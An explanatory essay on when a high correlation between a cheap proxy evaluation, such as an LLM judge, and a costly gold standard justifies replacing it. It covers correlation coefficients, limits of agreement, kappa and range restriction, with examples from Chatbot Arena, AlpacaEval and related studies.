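# When a High Correlation with a Gold Standard Justifies Replacing an Expensive Evaluation

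## The argument for replacing a costly evaluation

Researchers evaluate an AI system by giving it tasks and scoring what it does. For many tasks, the scoring they trust most is slow and expensive because experts have to read the answers, users have to try the product, or a robot has to work in a real kitchen. The *gold standard* is the evaluation whose result they treat as the truth. A *proxy* is a cheaper evaluation proposed as a substitute. The usual evidence for a proxy is a correlation. Researchers run both evaluations on the same models (the *validation models*), and if the models that do well on one also do well on the other, they stop running the gold standard or run it much less often.

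An *item* is a single unit that gets a score, such as an answer, an attempt at a task, or a comparison between two answers. A *model score* summarises the scores on all of a model's items, usually as an average. If a model answers 500 questions and the graders accept 350 of the answers, it has 500 items and a model score of 70%. Developers nearly always quote *model-level correlations* for their proxies, in which each model is one data point.

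A very common proxy is the *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. The gold standard is people doing the same job, and their time is expensive. For AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well chatbots follow instructions, 1,000 judgments from crowdworkers cost $300 and took about ten hours of work. According to the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, GPT-4 produced the same number for $13.60 in 24 minutes.

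A *simulated environment* replaces the place where a system will work. For a household robot, the gold standard is a trial in real kitchens, which requires hardware and someone to reset the scene and watch for accidents, and which can't be sped up. A simulator can run trials in a thousand virtual kitchens at once.

A *human baseline* is a measurement of how people perform on the tasks given to a model. The gold standard is to recruit qualified people and have them do the tasks under the model's conditions. If each of 100 tasks takes a professional eight hours, a single attempt at all of them takes 800 hours of skilled work, so researchers are tempted to use less qualified people, or to ask an expert how long the tasks would probably take. Expert work can be expensive even without a baseline. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the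 cost of assembling GPQA, a set of 500 difficult multiple-choice questions from domain experts, at over $120,000.

### Three correlation coefficients

Write x for a model's gold score and y for its proxy score. *Pearson's r* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the means over models. It is 1 when all points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. *Spearman's rho* is Pearson's r computed on ranks (1st, 2nd, 3rd) in place of scores, so it ignores how far apart the models are. *Kendall's tau* looks at pairs of models. It is the share of pairs that proxy and gold standard put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

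Take five invented models:

| Model | Gold rating | Proxy win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1200 | 52% |
| B | 1180 | 55% |
| C | 1120 | 40% |
| D | 1060 | 30% |
| E | 1000 | 15% |

Five models make ten pairs. The proxy orders nine pairs correctly but swaps A and B, so it gets the best model wrong. Kendall's tau is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the same table, Spearman's rho is 0.90 and Pearson's r is 0.99.

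Tau is the easiest of the three to turn into an error rate. If there are no ties and s is the share of pairs in the wrong order, then tau = (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s, so s = (1 − tau)/2. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.6 means that 20% are.

### Chatbot Arena and the correlations quoted against it

For chatbots, the gold standard in most of these comparisons has been Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from human votes. A visitor to the site types any question, gets answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the votes into scores. The model gives each chatbot a score ξ, sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)), and finds the scores that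 best fit the votes. The leaderboard shows them on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, about 8,000 for each model, and was receiving one or two thousand a day. The votes behind one model's score therefore amounted to at least four days of the whole site's traffic. The site, renamed Arena in January 2026, had collected more than 82 million votes by June of that year (Arena, 2026). But a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model this week still cannot wait for the public to vote on each, and can use the proxies instead.

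The best-known correlation is between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to the model under test and a baseline model, and a GPT-4 judge picks the better answer to each. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long, which raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The paper uses Spearman rather than Pearson because win rates and Elo ratings are related nonlinearly, so Pearson's r would fall short of 1 even if both ranked the models identically.

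*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) followed a few months later, with 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations and a GPT-4 judge that works through a checklist for each task. The paper reported a correlation of 0.95 for the benchmark's cheaper version, which costs about $5 per model. It is also the source of the 0.91 that people quote for Arena-Hard, a rival test of 500 difficult prompts. Both are Pearson correlations over only the six strongest models in its comparison.

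Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, cite 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91 together as examples of how the field establishes that a proxy is reliable. The three are not really comparable, and each proxy has other numbers too:

| Proxy | Models | Coefficient | Correlation | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 38 | Spearman | 0.98 | Dubois and colleagues |
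| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 20 | Spearman | 0.92 | Li and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 9 | Spearman | 0.82 | *Auto-Arena* |
| WildBench (score) | 6 | Pearson | 0.95 | Lin and colleagues |
| WildBench (score) | 14 | Kendall | 0.85 | Lin and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | 6 | Pearson | 0.91 | Lin and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | 20 | Spearman | 0.93 | Li and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | 20 | Kendall | 0.80 | Li and colleagues |
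| Arena-Hard | 9 | Spearman | 0.86 | *Auto-Arena* |

The nine-model figures come from *Auto-Arena* (2024), a paper that proposes a competing proxy. The gold standard also varies from row to row, since some researchers used the ranking for all English prompts and others the ranking for hard ones, at different dates. When Li and colleagues statistically removed the influence of answer length and formatting from both rankings, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation rose to 0.986, the figure in their abstract. Each reported correlation of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard with human preference therefore applies only to a particular set of models and a particular version of the votes.

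Arena-Hard is a real case of the invented example. Its tau of 0.80 across 20 models means that about 19 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order, which is more than most readers would guess from a Spearman correlation of 0.93.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody replaces an evaluation because of a coefficient alone. The full argument runs roughly like this:

1. The correlation between proxy and gold standard is high.
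2. Researchers measured it at the level at which someone will make the decision.
3. It exists because the proxy picks up what the gold standard picks up, and not because of which models they compared or because able models do well on every test.
4. The gold standard is sound.
5. The agreement will hold for new models, including stronger ones.
6. It will still hold once developers use the proxy to choose and train their models.

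Therefore the proxy's result can stand in for the gold standard's.

By itself, the published correlation supports only the argument's first premise, and even that support can be weak. AlpacaEval's documentation lists correlations for different judges, some as high as 0.98, but its developers advise against choosing a judge mainly on that basis because the correlations were computed from nine models.

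The *level* of a decision is what it is about: a whole model, a difference between two versions, or one answer. The correlation has to be measured at the same level as the decision, so a correlation across models is evidence about whole models. It also has to be measured on the same kind of task. Bavaresco (2025) compared eleven language models with human annotators on 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied substantially with the property being judged, the annotators' expertise, and whether a human or a model had written the text. A good correlation on everyday chat is therefore weak evidence about summaries of medical records, for example.

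WildBench's own comparison bears on the premise about what produces the correlation. Average answer length, with no judge, has a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the Arena ratings over 14 models. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the better models in that group tended to write more. Part of the much higher correlation for a judge that reads the answers could also come from traits that, like length, merely accompany quality. The choice of models can also raise the correlation, since almost any test will rank GPT-4 above a small open model from the year before.

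If the gold standard measures the wrong thing, so does a proxy that predicts it accurately. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may attend more to surface features than to factual accuracy. In *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?*, Reiter (2024) thinks language models can replace most studies in which crowdworkers rate texts on a numerical scale, but not high-quality evaluation that relies on domain experts or measures real-world impact. This seems right, because a correlation with crowdworkers' ratings can at most justify replacing crowdworkers.

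Lin and colleagues singled out the top six models because they expected future models to compete with the leaders, and so gave more weight to agreement among them. This is sensible, but six models from early 2024 are a small sample to forecast from. Two years later, different models topped the leaderboard, and applying the old correlation coefficients to them is extrapolation.

As for the last premise, researchers measure a correlation on models that developers built with many aims. The correlation becomes less informative when developers aim at the proxy itself, as they now do. Xu and colleagues found that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation (training a model on judgments of which answer is better) report results from AlpacaEval and no other evaluator. Dubois and colleagues add that using AlpacaEval as a leaderboard exposed biases that developers could exploit, in ways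 that would probably not have worked on people.

### Five uses of a proxy

How much of this argument someone needs depends on how they will use the proxy. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the LMSYS post that introduced Arena-Hard, says that people generally use benchmarks to select models rather than to certify their performance. Even selection includes several quite different tasks.

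*Coarse screening* is the least demanding use of a proxy. For example, a team with thirty candidate models may want to drop the clearly bad ones and send the rest to human raters. A high correlation over a wide range of models is good evidence that the proxy can do this, provided the candidates resemble the models used to validate it. The human raters will catch a weak model that passes the screen, but they never see the models that were dropped, so the cutoff should be lenient enough to keep borderline models.

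*Ranking* requires the proxy to order the models in contention correctly. Errors tend to occur between adjacent models, and people usually care most about those at the top, as with A and B above. The proxy also needs enough precision to separate them. MT-Bench, an older test of 80 questions with an LLM judge, has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena over 20 models, yet Li and colleagues found non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of model pairs. That may be precise enough for screening, but many of the differences between models are within the noise.

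*Detecting a small improvement* is a routine task in model development, such as when developers check whether a new training recipe helped. Evidence that an evaluation can do this has to come from pairs of similar models, because a correlation over all models is a poor guide. For AlpacaEval, Xu and colleagues report a tau of 0.86 overall but 0.19 for models less than two points apart. Small differences are also normal among the best models. In early September 2026, the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard all scored between 1492 and 1507, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 15-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 52 votes in 100.

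*Checking an absolute threshold* depends on how far the proxy's scores are from the gold standard's, which none of the three coefficients measures. Suppose a company will release a model only if it handles at least 80% of test cases correctly, and five models score 62, 71, 78, 85 and 88 on the gold standard. A lenient judge gives each of them ten points more, so they score 72, 81, 88, 95 and 98. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall are all exactly 1, but two models pass on the gold standard and four pass on the proxy. The ten points are the *judge bias*, the average amount by which a proxy over- or under-scores a given model. A bias that is the same for every model does not affect the correlation. AlpacaEval's developers say it should not replace human evaluation in high-stakes decisions such as model release, though for other reasons: its instructions may not represent advanced use, its judge may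 reward style over accuracy, and it does not measure the risks a model could cause.

*Deciding single cases* means acting on the verdict about one item, such as whether a particular answer to a customer was correct. This use depends on *per-item agreement*, how often the proxy and the gold standard give the same verdict on the same item. AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with human rankings of nine models, but it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 69.2% of individual comparisons, so it would go against the human majority about three times in ten. Much of this disagreement comes from the task, since a single human annotator agreed with the majority 65.7% of the time.

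## Agreement about models and agreement about single answers

A proxy can agree with a gold standard on the order of the models, on each model's score, or on the verdict for each item. Identical verdicts guarantee identical scores, and identical scores guarantee an identical order, but the reverse is not true. Suppose people accept 80 of model A's 100 answers and 60 of model B's. A judge that accepts 70 and 50 ranks the models correctly but gets both scores wrong. Even a judge that accepts 80 and 60 may disagree with people about individual answers. If it accepts the 20 of A's answers that people rejected and rejects 20 that they accepted, it still gives A a score of 80 but disagrees with them on 40 of the 100 answers.

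Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, observe that research on LLM judges mainly tests validity by correlation with human judgment. A correlation over models tests whether the judge and the humans rank the models in a similar order and, for Pearson's r, whether their scores lie near a straight line, which need not be the line where the two scores are equal.

### Shifts, stretches and limits of agreement

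Suppose the proxy score is y = a + bx, where x is the gold score and b is positive. Pearson's r is then exactly 1 for any such a and b, because subtracting the means removes a, and b cancels from the numerator and denominator. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are also 1, because y puts the scores in the same order as x.

The lenient judge from the discussion of thresholds, which added ten points to gold scores of 62, 71, 78, 85 and 88, has a = 10 and b = 1. A judge that avoids extreme marks, with y = 38.4 + 0.5x, would give the same five models 69.4, 73.9, 77.4, 80.9 and 82.4. The average matches the gold average of 76.8 and the correlation is still 1, but the gaps between models are half as large. A two-point improvement on this proxy therefore corresponds to a four-point improvement in the gold score.

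Judges can also exaggerate the differences between models. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) had 48 judges score the answers of 63 models to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Some judges consistently widened the gap between strong and weak models, and the paper calls these judges decisive.

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), Martin Bland and Douglas Altman asked how to tell whether a new measurement method agrees with an established one well enough to replace it. Researchers were using correlation coefficients to decide, which Bland and Altman called misleading. Their alternative, described in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1992), uses the mean and standard deviation of the differences between the two methods.

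Each model's difference is its proxy score minus its gold score. If the differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the *limits of agreement* are d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s, and about 95% of differences fall between them if the distribution is roughly normal. The limits are in the units of the score, so a user can compare them with the largest error acceptable for a decision. A plot of each difference against the average of the two scores also shows whether one scale is stretched relative to the other, because the points then follow a slope.

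The *concordance correlation coefficient*, which the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, puts the same information into one number:

ρ_c = 2s_xy / ( s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)² )

Here s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of scores and s_x² and s_y² are their variances. The coefficient is 1 only if every proxy score equals its gold score. A difference in means enlarges the denominator, which lowers the coefficient below Pearson's r, and a difference in spread also lowers it.

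| Judge | Pearson's r | Mean difference | Limits of agreement | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ten points | 1.00 | +10 | +10 to +10 | 0.64 |
| Halves every gap | 1.00 | 0 | −10.4 to +10.4 | 0.80 |

Lin's coefficient is convenient for comparing many judges, but a value of 0.64 could come from a judge that is lenient, compresses the scale or is merely erratic. A lenient judge is much easier to correct than an erratic one, so the limits of agreement are usually more useful.

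*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compares language-model judges with one another and shows that their scores can correlate strongly without agreeing. The scores of DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 correlated at 0.82, with a mean difference of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.120. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated better, at 0.895, but Gemini's scores were 0.122 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.090. The limits of agreement are about −0.23 to +0.24 for the first pair and −0.30 to +0.05 for the second (DeepSeek minus Gemini). A team that replaced DeepSeek v3.2 with Gemini because of the higher correlation would see its scores rise by about 0.12 on average for the same answers.

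The discrepancy can also be concentrated in one model. *FindLink* (2026), a paper on assessing connections between scientific findings, compares average human and judge scores for 12 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Pearson's r is 0.958, and the two averages are within half a point of each other for nine of the systems. But Hunyuan-7B averaged 3.48 from human reviewers and 2.25 from the judge. Despite the high correlation, the judge's score would badly mislead anyone considering that system.

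### Verdicts and Cohen's kappa

When the verdict is a category, such as "correct" or "incorrect", some of the per-item agreement between two graders is luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

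Because P_e depends on how common each label is, so does kappa. Take a judge that wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers and wrongly approves one in ten incorrect ones. Its raw agreement with the gold standard is 90% on any mixture of answers, but its kappa isn't constant:

| Share of answers that are correct | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
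| 90% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 |
| 95% | 90% | 82% | 0.43 |

Some of this drop is appropriate. If 95% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has 95% agreement but a kappa of 0, because it does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. But the table also shows that kappas are not comparable across datasets with different proportions of correct answers, and that a judge's kappa can fall simply because the models it grades have improved. The judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers, reported separately, avoid this problem and are easy to include alongside kappa.

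Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used Cohen's kappa in an early version of *Judging the Judges*, then replaced it with Scott's pi, citing well-documented theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi computes chance agreement from the two graders' pooled label rates. It is much more informative than raw agreement. One judge, Llama-3 8B, matched human graders on well over 80% of answers to trivia questions but had a pi of only 0.59. But pi also depends on the mixture of labels, so it doesn't remove the difficulty in the table.

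### Why averages agree better than answers

A proxy can agree poorly with the gold standard on individual items and still have a very high correlation with it across models. To see why, suppose model i has a true quality q_i, which varies across models with variance v. On each item, the gold score is q_i plus noise, and the proxy score is q_i plus separate noise. Both kinds of noise have variance w and are independent of each other and from item to item.

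The only thing that a gold score and a proxy score share is q_i, so their covariance is v. Each has total variance v + w. Over single items from many models, their correlation is therefore v/(v + w). Now average each model's scores over n items. The covariance is still v, but the variance of the noise falls to w/n, so the correlation becomes

r = v / (v + w/n)

Suppose v = 0.01, so the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and w = 0.2, which is about the noise variance of a pass/fail mark for a model that passes 70% of items.

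| Items per model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.96 |

The judge is the same in every row. Its marks on single answers are almost unrelated to the human graders' marks, although someone who hears "0.96 correlation with human graders" would probably assume that the judge nearly always agrees with them. Psychologists have used an equivalent formula, Spearman–Brown, for over a century to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. If r₁ is the correlation for one item, the correlation for n items is nr₁/(1 + (n − 1)r₁).

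The example is extreme, because people and judges read the same answers and usually share some opinion about each one. It also leaves out judge bias. Suppose the judge overrates some models and underrates others by amounts that vary across models with variance u. These errors are the same on every item for a given model, so averaging over items doesn't reduce them. As n grows, the correlation approaches √(v/(v + u)) instead of 1. If the biases have a standard deviation of five points (u = 0.0025), the limit is 0.89. Even with a correlation that high, if the biases are independent and normally distributed, the judge ranks two models with a true difference of three points in the wrong order about a third of the time, however many items it scores.

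Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, test this distinction between noise and bias well. They took 4,000 human-voted Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models and had five judges decide them again. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the verdict counted as a tie. For 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, they also resampled the verdicts to see whether 25, 50 or 100 verdicts would reliably reproduce the human result.

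| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs not reproduced (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |

Flash-Lite put only two of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order despite its kappa of 0.30, because averaging its verdicts removed their noise. On 22 of the 23 clear pairs, 25 of its verdicts were enough, whereas human votes needed at least 50 on eight pairs. For the last three judges in the table, more verdicts didn't help on the pairs they got wrong, because those errors came from bias. Luna favoured Anthropic's models by 0.245 more than the human voters did (on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss 0) and marked down every other company's.

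The kappas are low partly because each human verdict is one visitor's vote, and partly because the study excluded human ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, so its result may reflect that setting more than the model. Still, the study had preregistered the hypothesis that rankings would be stable despite low agreement on verdicts, with a median tau above 0.8, and the median was 0.67. Errors on single items average out for some judges but not for others.

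*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports similar trouble on MT-Bench, where three models came first depending on which of five judges did the scoring. One of them, a Qwen model, tied for first when it judged itself but came last in the panel's consensus ranking. On a second benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order, so the size of the problem depends on the task as well as the judge.

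### Two studies that measured agreement on single answers

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether language models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. To measure that behaviour, 151 people rated 300 answers from 25 models on five traits, and three LLM judges rated the same answers and 2,200 others. Across single answers, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Across models, on the same 300 answers, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78.

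The table gives the per-item figures as intraclass correlations, another measure of how closely two sets of ratings match, because the paper reports those for all five traits.

| Trait | Single answers (intraclass) | Models, same 300 answers (Pearson) | Models, judges rating all 2,500 (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
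| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Averaging helped a lot for boldness but hardly at all for verbosity. It also helped less than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. With about 12 answers per model, the formula predicts increases from 0.14 to 0.66 and from 0.60 to 0.95, but Contreras found increases to only 0.38 and 0.78.

The shortfall has two likely causes. The first is judge bias. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words a model wrote, but the human ratings correlated at only 0.44, so the judges probably rated the verbosity of wordy models too high consistently across answers. The second is that some of the per-item agreement did not come from differences between models. For example, a few of the 20 prompts invited caution, and people and judges could both recognise a cautious answer whichever model wrote it. That kind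 of agreement raises the correlation over single answers but is lost when the ratings are averaged for each model.

The figures in the middle column are also somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover low, medium and high judge scores, which spreads the ratings out and raises correlations. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 answers, the correlation for guardedness fell to 0.63, and with 25 models its 95% confidence interval is 0.18 to 0.84.

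Per-item agreement can be much higher when the task is to check an answer against a reference. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had 54 judges mark 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and compared their marks with those of three experts. The correlation was calculated over single answers, and 36 of the 54 judges reached the paper's threshold of 0.80.

These 36 judges then took a stricter test based on kappa. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and a judge passed if its average kappa with the experts was no more than one standard deviation below that. Of the 36, 27 passed. Four of those agreed with the experts more closely than the experts typically agreed among themselves, which could mean that they were more reliable or that they missed subtleties on which experts reasonably differ.

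The paper concludes that correlation alone is not enough for choosing a judge. This is true in principle, but its data are weak evidence for it. The 27 judges that passed are the 27 with the highest correlations. The lowest of them has an r of 0.826 and the best of the judges that failed has 0.823, so raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same judges without using kappa. The paper's example of why both tests are necessary, a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45, is hypothetical, and none of the 54 judges resembles it. A three-point scale with a reference answer probably leaves little room for a judge to be consistently harsh or lenient. On a 100-point scale with no reference, kappa or the limits of agreement would add more.

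### What 90% agreement guarantees

It is tempting to think that high per-item agreement at least settles the matter of ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that it doesn't. They consider pass/fail scores. Let b be a model's true pass rate, p the probability that the judge passes an answer that deserves to pass, and q the probability that it fails one that deserves to fail. Then:

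agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The bias is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails, and the disagreement is the sum of these two shares. If the two kinds of error are equally common, they cancel and the model's score is right. If all the errors are of one kind, the bias is as large as the disagreement.

Proposition 2 in the paper states that, in the worst case, an agreement of r allows a judge bias as high as 1 − r or as low as −(1 − r). The upper value is possible whenever b is at most r, because there are then enough bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. The lower value is possible whenever 1 − b is at most r, because there are then enough good answers for the judge to fail by mistake.

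For example, suppose model A has a true pass rate of 70% and model B has one of 55%, and the judge agrees with the gold standard on 90% of the answers from each. If the judge's errors on A are all wrongly failed answers and its errors on B are all wrongly passed ones, A scores 60% and B scores 65%, so the judge ranks B above A. When the agreement rate on each model is r, the judge's order is guaranteed to be correct only if the true pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. To guarantee the order of two models that differ by two points, agreement has to be above 99% on both.

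This worst case is far too pessimistic for typical judges. For AlpacaEval's original judge, which had 69.2% agreement, the guarantee would cover only gaps of more than 61 points, yet the judge's ranking of nine models was very close to the human ranking. The worst case occurs only when a judge errs in opposite directions on the two models being compared, and many judges err in roughly the same direction on all models.

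But some don't. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, the small judge Gemma 2B scored some models above the human graders' marks and others far below. Gera and colleagues make the general point that item-level benchmarks for judges count errors without recording how they are distributed across the models being judged, though that distribution can change a ranking. Anyone who already has gold labels can find the distribution by counting wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers for each model separately, which gives information that an overall agreement rate of 90% doesn't.

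### Which uses need which kind of agreement

The uses of a proxy differ in what has to match the gold standard, and so in what a validation study should report:

| Use | What has to match | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse screening | Rough order | Correlation over a wide range of models, and good models lost at the cutoff |
| Ranking | Order of the contenders | Tau among those contenders |
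| Detecting a small improvement | Order within close pairs | Share of close pairs in the right order |
| Checking an absolute threshold | Scores near the threshold | Mean difference and limits of agreement |
| Deciding single cases | Verdict on each item | Both error rates, with kappa |

For the uses in the first three rows, there is a strong case for validating only the ranking. A team choosing among six versions of a model wants the best one, and whether human graders would have given that version 71% or 78% doesn't affect the choice. Sometimes there is no true score to match. Chatbot Arena predicts votes only from the differences between models' ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating wouldn't change the predictions.

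Requiring per-item agreement would also rule out some very good instruments. One of the graders that Thakur and colleagues tested was a simple text search, which marks an answer correct if it contains one of the reference answers. Its Scott's pi with human graders was only 0.64, but its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with theirs. It ranked the models as accurately as GPT-4 Turbo did and more accurately than the better Llama judges, at almost no cost. Its many mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the models.

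A researcher who needs a judge for ranking models should therefore test how well it ranks them, because choosing it by its accuracy on single items can lead to the wrong choice. In *JuStRank*, the best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a tau of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, and a reward model (a model trained to score the quality of answers) with about a ninth as many parameters had 0.82. The judges that did best on an item-level benchmark were not always the best at ranking. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion.

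This case for ranking-only validation seems right, provided the judge's bias is similar, though not necessarily identical, for all the models in the ranking. Dorner and colleagues show that, with enough items, the ranking is correct if the bias on every model is less than half the smallest gap between any two of them. If the models are ten points apart, the bias can be almost five points in either direction, and a decent judge may well stay within that limit. The limit falls to half a point for models one point apart, and a high correlation over a varied group of models is no evidence that a judge's bias is that small.

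Ranking-only validation does not support the last two rows of the table. Even good per-item agreement may not be enough to tell whether a model meets a threshold. The best judges in Thakur and colleagues' study had excellent per-item agreement with humans on easy trivia questions, but their scores still differed from the human ones by up to five points. A company that requires 80% would need to allow for an error of that size, or use a small gold sample to estimate the judge's bias on the model in question.

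A good average rate of agreement is not enough for decisions about single answers, because the user also wants to know which verdicts to distrust. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that sending a person the kinds of answers that people find hard to judge would solve this problem. The study compared eight human raters with 17 small open-weight judges on 1,600 news summaries. As an indicator of how hard a case was to judge, it used the gap between the actual ratings and those predicted by a statistical model that accounted for each summary's quality and each rater's severity.

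The human raters' and the judges' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of difficulty correlated at only 0.15. When the comparison included only the expert raters and the larger judges, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for difficulty. The judges had particular trouble deciding whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. 75% of those cases were hard for the judges, compared with 51% for the human raters. On coherence, the human raters had more trouble than the judges. If a newsroom used these judges to approve summaries and had editors check only those that seemed hard to a person, many of the judges' least reliable verdicts on factual consistency would go unchecked.

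## How the number and spread of tested models shape the correlation

The correlation between a proxy and a gold standard depends on which models are tested as well as the proxy. With the same judge, questions and human raters, researchers can find a correlation of 0.95 in one set of models and 0.3 in another. The main reason is usually that the sets differ in how far apart their models' scores are.

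### Range restriction

Suppose a judge's score for a model typically differs by about three points from the score human raters would give it. Errors of that size seldom change the order of models whose scores range from 30% to 80%, so the correlation with human scores is high. If the models all score between 70% and 73%, the same errors often change the order, and the correlation is low even though the judge is just as accurate. *Range restriction* is the drop in correlation that occurs when the models being compared have closer scores than the models used to validate the judge.

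Let r be the correlation among the validation models, and let k be the standard deviation of the new models' gold scores divided by that of the validation models' gold scores. The correlation to expect among the new models is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The formula follows from assuming that the proxy score is y = a + bx + e, where x is the gold score and the error e has the same variance s² for every model. If the gold scores of the validation models have standard deviation σ, then r² = b²σ²/(b²σ² + s²), so s² = b²σ²(1 − r²)/r². For the new models, the standard deviation is kσ and s² is unchanged. Substituting both into the expression for r² gives the formula.

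| Spread of new models (k) | r = 0.90 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.95 means the proxy puts about 10% of pairs in the wrong order. That share rises to 29% at a correlation of 0.61 and 41% at 0.29, which is not much better than chance. The formula also applies when the spread of scores increases. With k = 4, a correlation of 0.61 rises to 0.95, so a developer can raise a mediocre correlation to an excellent one by adding much weaker models to the comparison.

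The formula assumes that the relation between the two scores is linear, that the proxy's errors are equally large for weak and strong models, and that the new models differ from the old ones only in their spread. Real proxies don't follow it exactly. Xu and colleagues list WildBench and Chatbot Arena scores for 21 models, which makes it possible to check. Dividing the models into thirds by Arena score gives:

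| Models | Standard deviation of Arena scores | Pearson's r from the formula | Actual Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 83 | | 0.97 |
| Top 7 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Middle 7 | 27 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Bottom 7 | 41 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

All three correlations are below 0.97, but WildBench did better than the formula predicts at the top and worse in the middle. Seven models are too few to show whether that difference is real.

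A narrow range of model quality can also make a good proxy look bad, because gold scores contain noise. Among similar models, that noise can be as large as the true differences in quality. Even a proxy that measured true quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with the gold scores, so a low correlation among similar models doesn't show that the proxy is worse than researchers thought.

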